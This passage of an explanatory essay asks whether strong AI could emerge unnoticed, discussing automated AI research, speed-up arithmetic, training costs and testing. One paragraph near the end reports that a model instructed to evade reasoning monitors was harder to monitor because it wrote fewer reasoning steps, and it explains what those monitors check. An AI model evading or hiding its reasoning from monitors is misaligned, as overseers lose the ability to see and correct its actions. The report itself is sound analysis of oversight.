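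Governments probably wouldn't notice first. American officials reviewed Astra before its release under a voluntary arrangement, and the European Commission gains the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market, according to TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Until a company releases a model, outsiders depend mostly on that company's tests and its willingness to publish the results.

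### AI systems that do AI research

Charles Goodyear discovered how to make stable rubber by accident, but he was there to see it. If AI systems choose experiments, run them and keep whatever works, strong AI could come from a step that no person planned or examined closely.

Companies have begun to move in this direction. Axios reports that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, the first time it had done so. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

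Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact level is doubtful. The rise is harder to dismiss, because the ratings would have to have become far more generous within six months to account for all of it.

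Also in September 2026, more than 20 researchers wrote in a paper that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but that doesn't make extrapolating from a trend any more reliable.

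There is contrary evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. The experiment covered only two papers, and newer models have come out since. Still, it suggests that an agent can do the practical work of research but be poor at judging which results are worth having.

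Anthropic itself has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. That is less surprising than it may seem beside the figure of 26%. Suppose that AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If f is 0.26, even an infinitely fast AI would speed up the project by only

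1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

The formula also shows how the pace could change later. With an AI that works ten times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1.3 when it does 26% of the work, 1.8 when it does half, 5.3 when it does 90% and 9.2 when it does 99%. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, when few human tasks remain to slow the work. A company that watched only its overall pace would see little change for a long time and then a large, rapid increase. Measuring f, the share of work done by AI, would give it more warning, which is a good reason to keep an index like Anthropic's despite its faults.

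These calculations leave out computing power. Many ideas about training have to be tested on thousands of chips, and an AI that thinks of ideas faster doesn't make the chips run faster. But it could choose better experiments and so need fewer. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which will matter more.

Automated research could lead to strong AI with less planning, though the result would still be intended. OpenAI has announced the goal and the date, and the machines would be carrying out its research programme. But people might no longer know why the successful change worked, or might not have time to find out before the next one.

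### What cost and testing rule out

OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run so far, using more than 100,000 graphics processing units at a site in Texas. A laboratory has a purpose for a run that expensive, and OpenAI's was to make a more capable general model. A team with a narrower aim would usually have narrower data and far less computing power, so it would be unlikely to produce a general intelligence by accident.

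Falling costs weaken this argument less than one might expect. If training became three times as efficient every year, as it recently has by Astral Codex Ten's estimate, a result that costs $500 million today would cost

$500 million / 3⁵ ≈ $2 million

in five years. A firm might then train a very capable model for a modest commercial purpose. But the leading laboratories would have been spending hundreds of millions on the same methods throughout those years, so if the methods could produce strong AI at all, one of them would probably have got there first. The exception is a cheap new idea of the sort Szilard had in 1933, which could let a small team overtake the laboratories.

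Testing also makes it unlikely that a leading company would overlook a broadly capable model for long. OpenAI published dozens of Astra's scores at launch, in subjects from mathematics and medicine to computer use. Tests have also stopped a release. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Customers also try a new model on so many kinds of work that one of them would soon find an important ability the company had missed.

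Monitoring gives less assurance, because OpenAI's monitors check a model's written reasoning for dangerous or unauthorised actions and aren't designed to detect that it has become more intelligent. Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring, which OpenAI attributes partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. A better model may therefore leave less evidence of how it reached an answer. Pachocki accepts that as models become more capable, it gets harder to understand exactly what they can do, and has said that OpenAI must be willing to slow down if it loses confidence in its safety.

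A company also can't test every way people will use a model. ARC Prize also let Astra play its games in a set-up called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, another to handle fights with guards and a third to predict the movements of patrols, and it checked its predictions against what it saw. In longer runs it built small software libraries. ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together, since its human players had no such help. If a customer connected a future model to better tools or a better memory than its makers had tried, the combination might be a strong AI even though the model had failed the company's tests.
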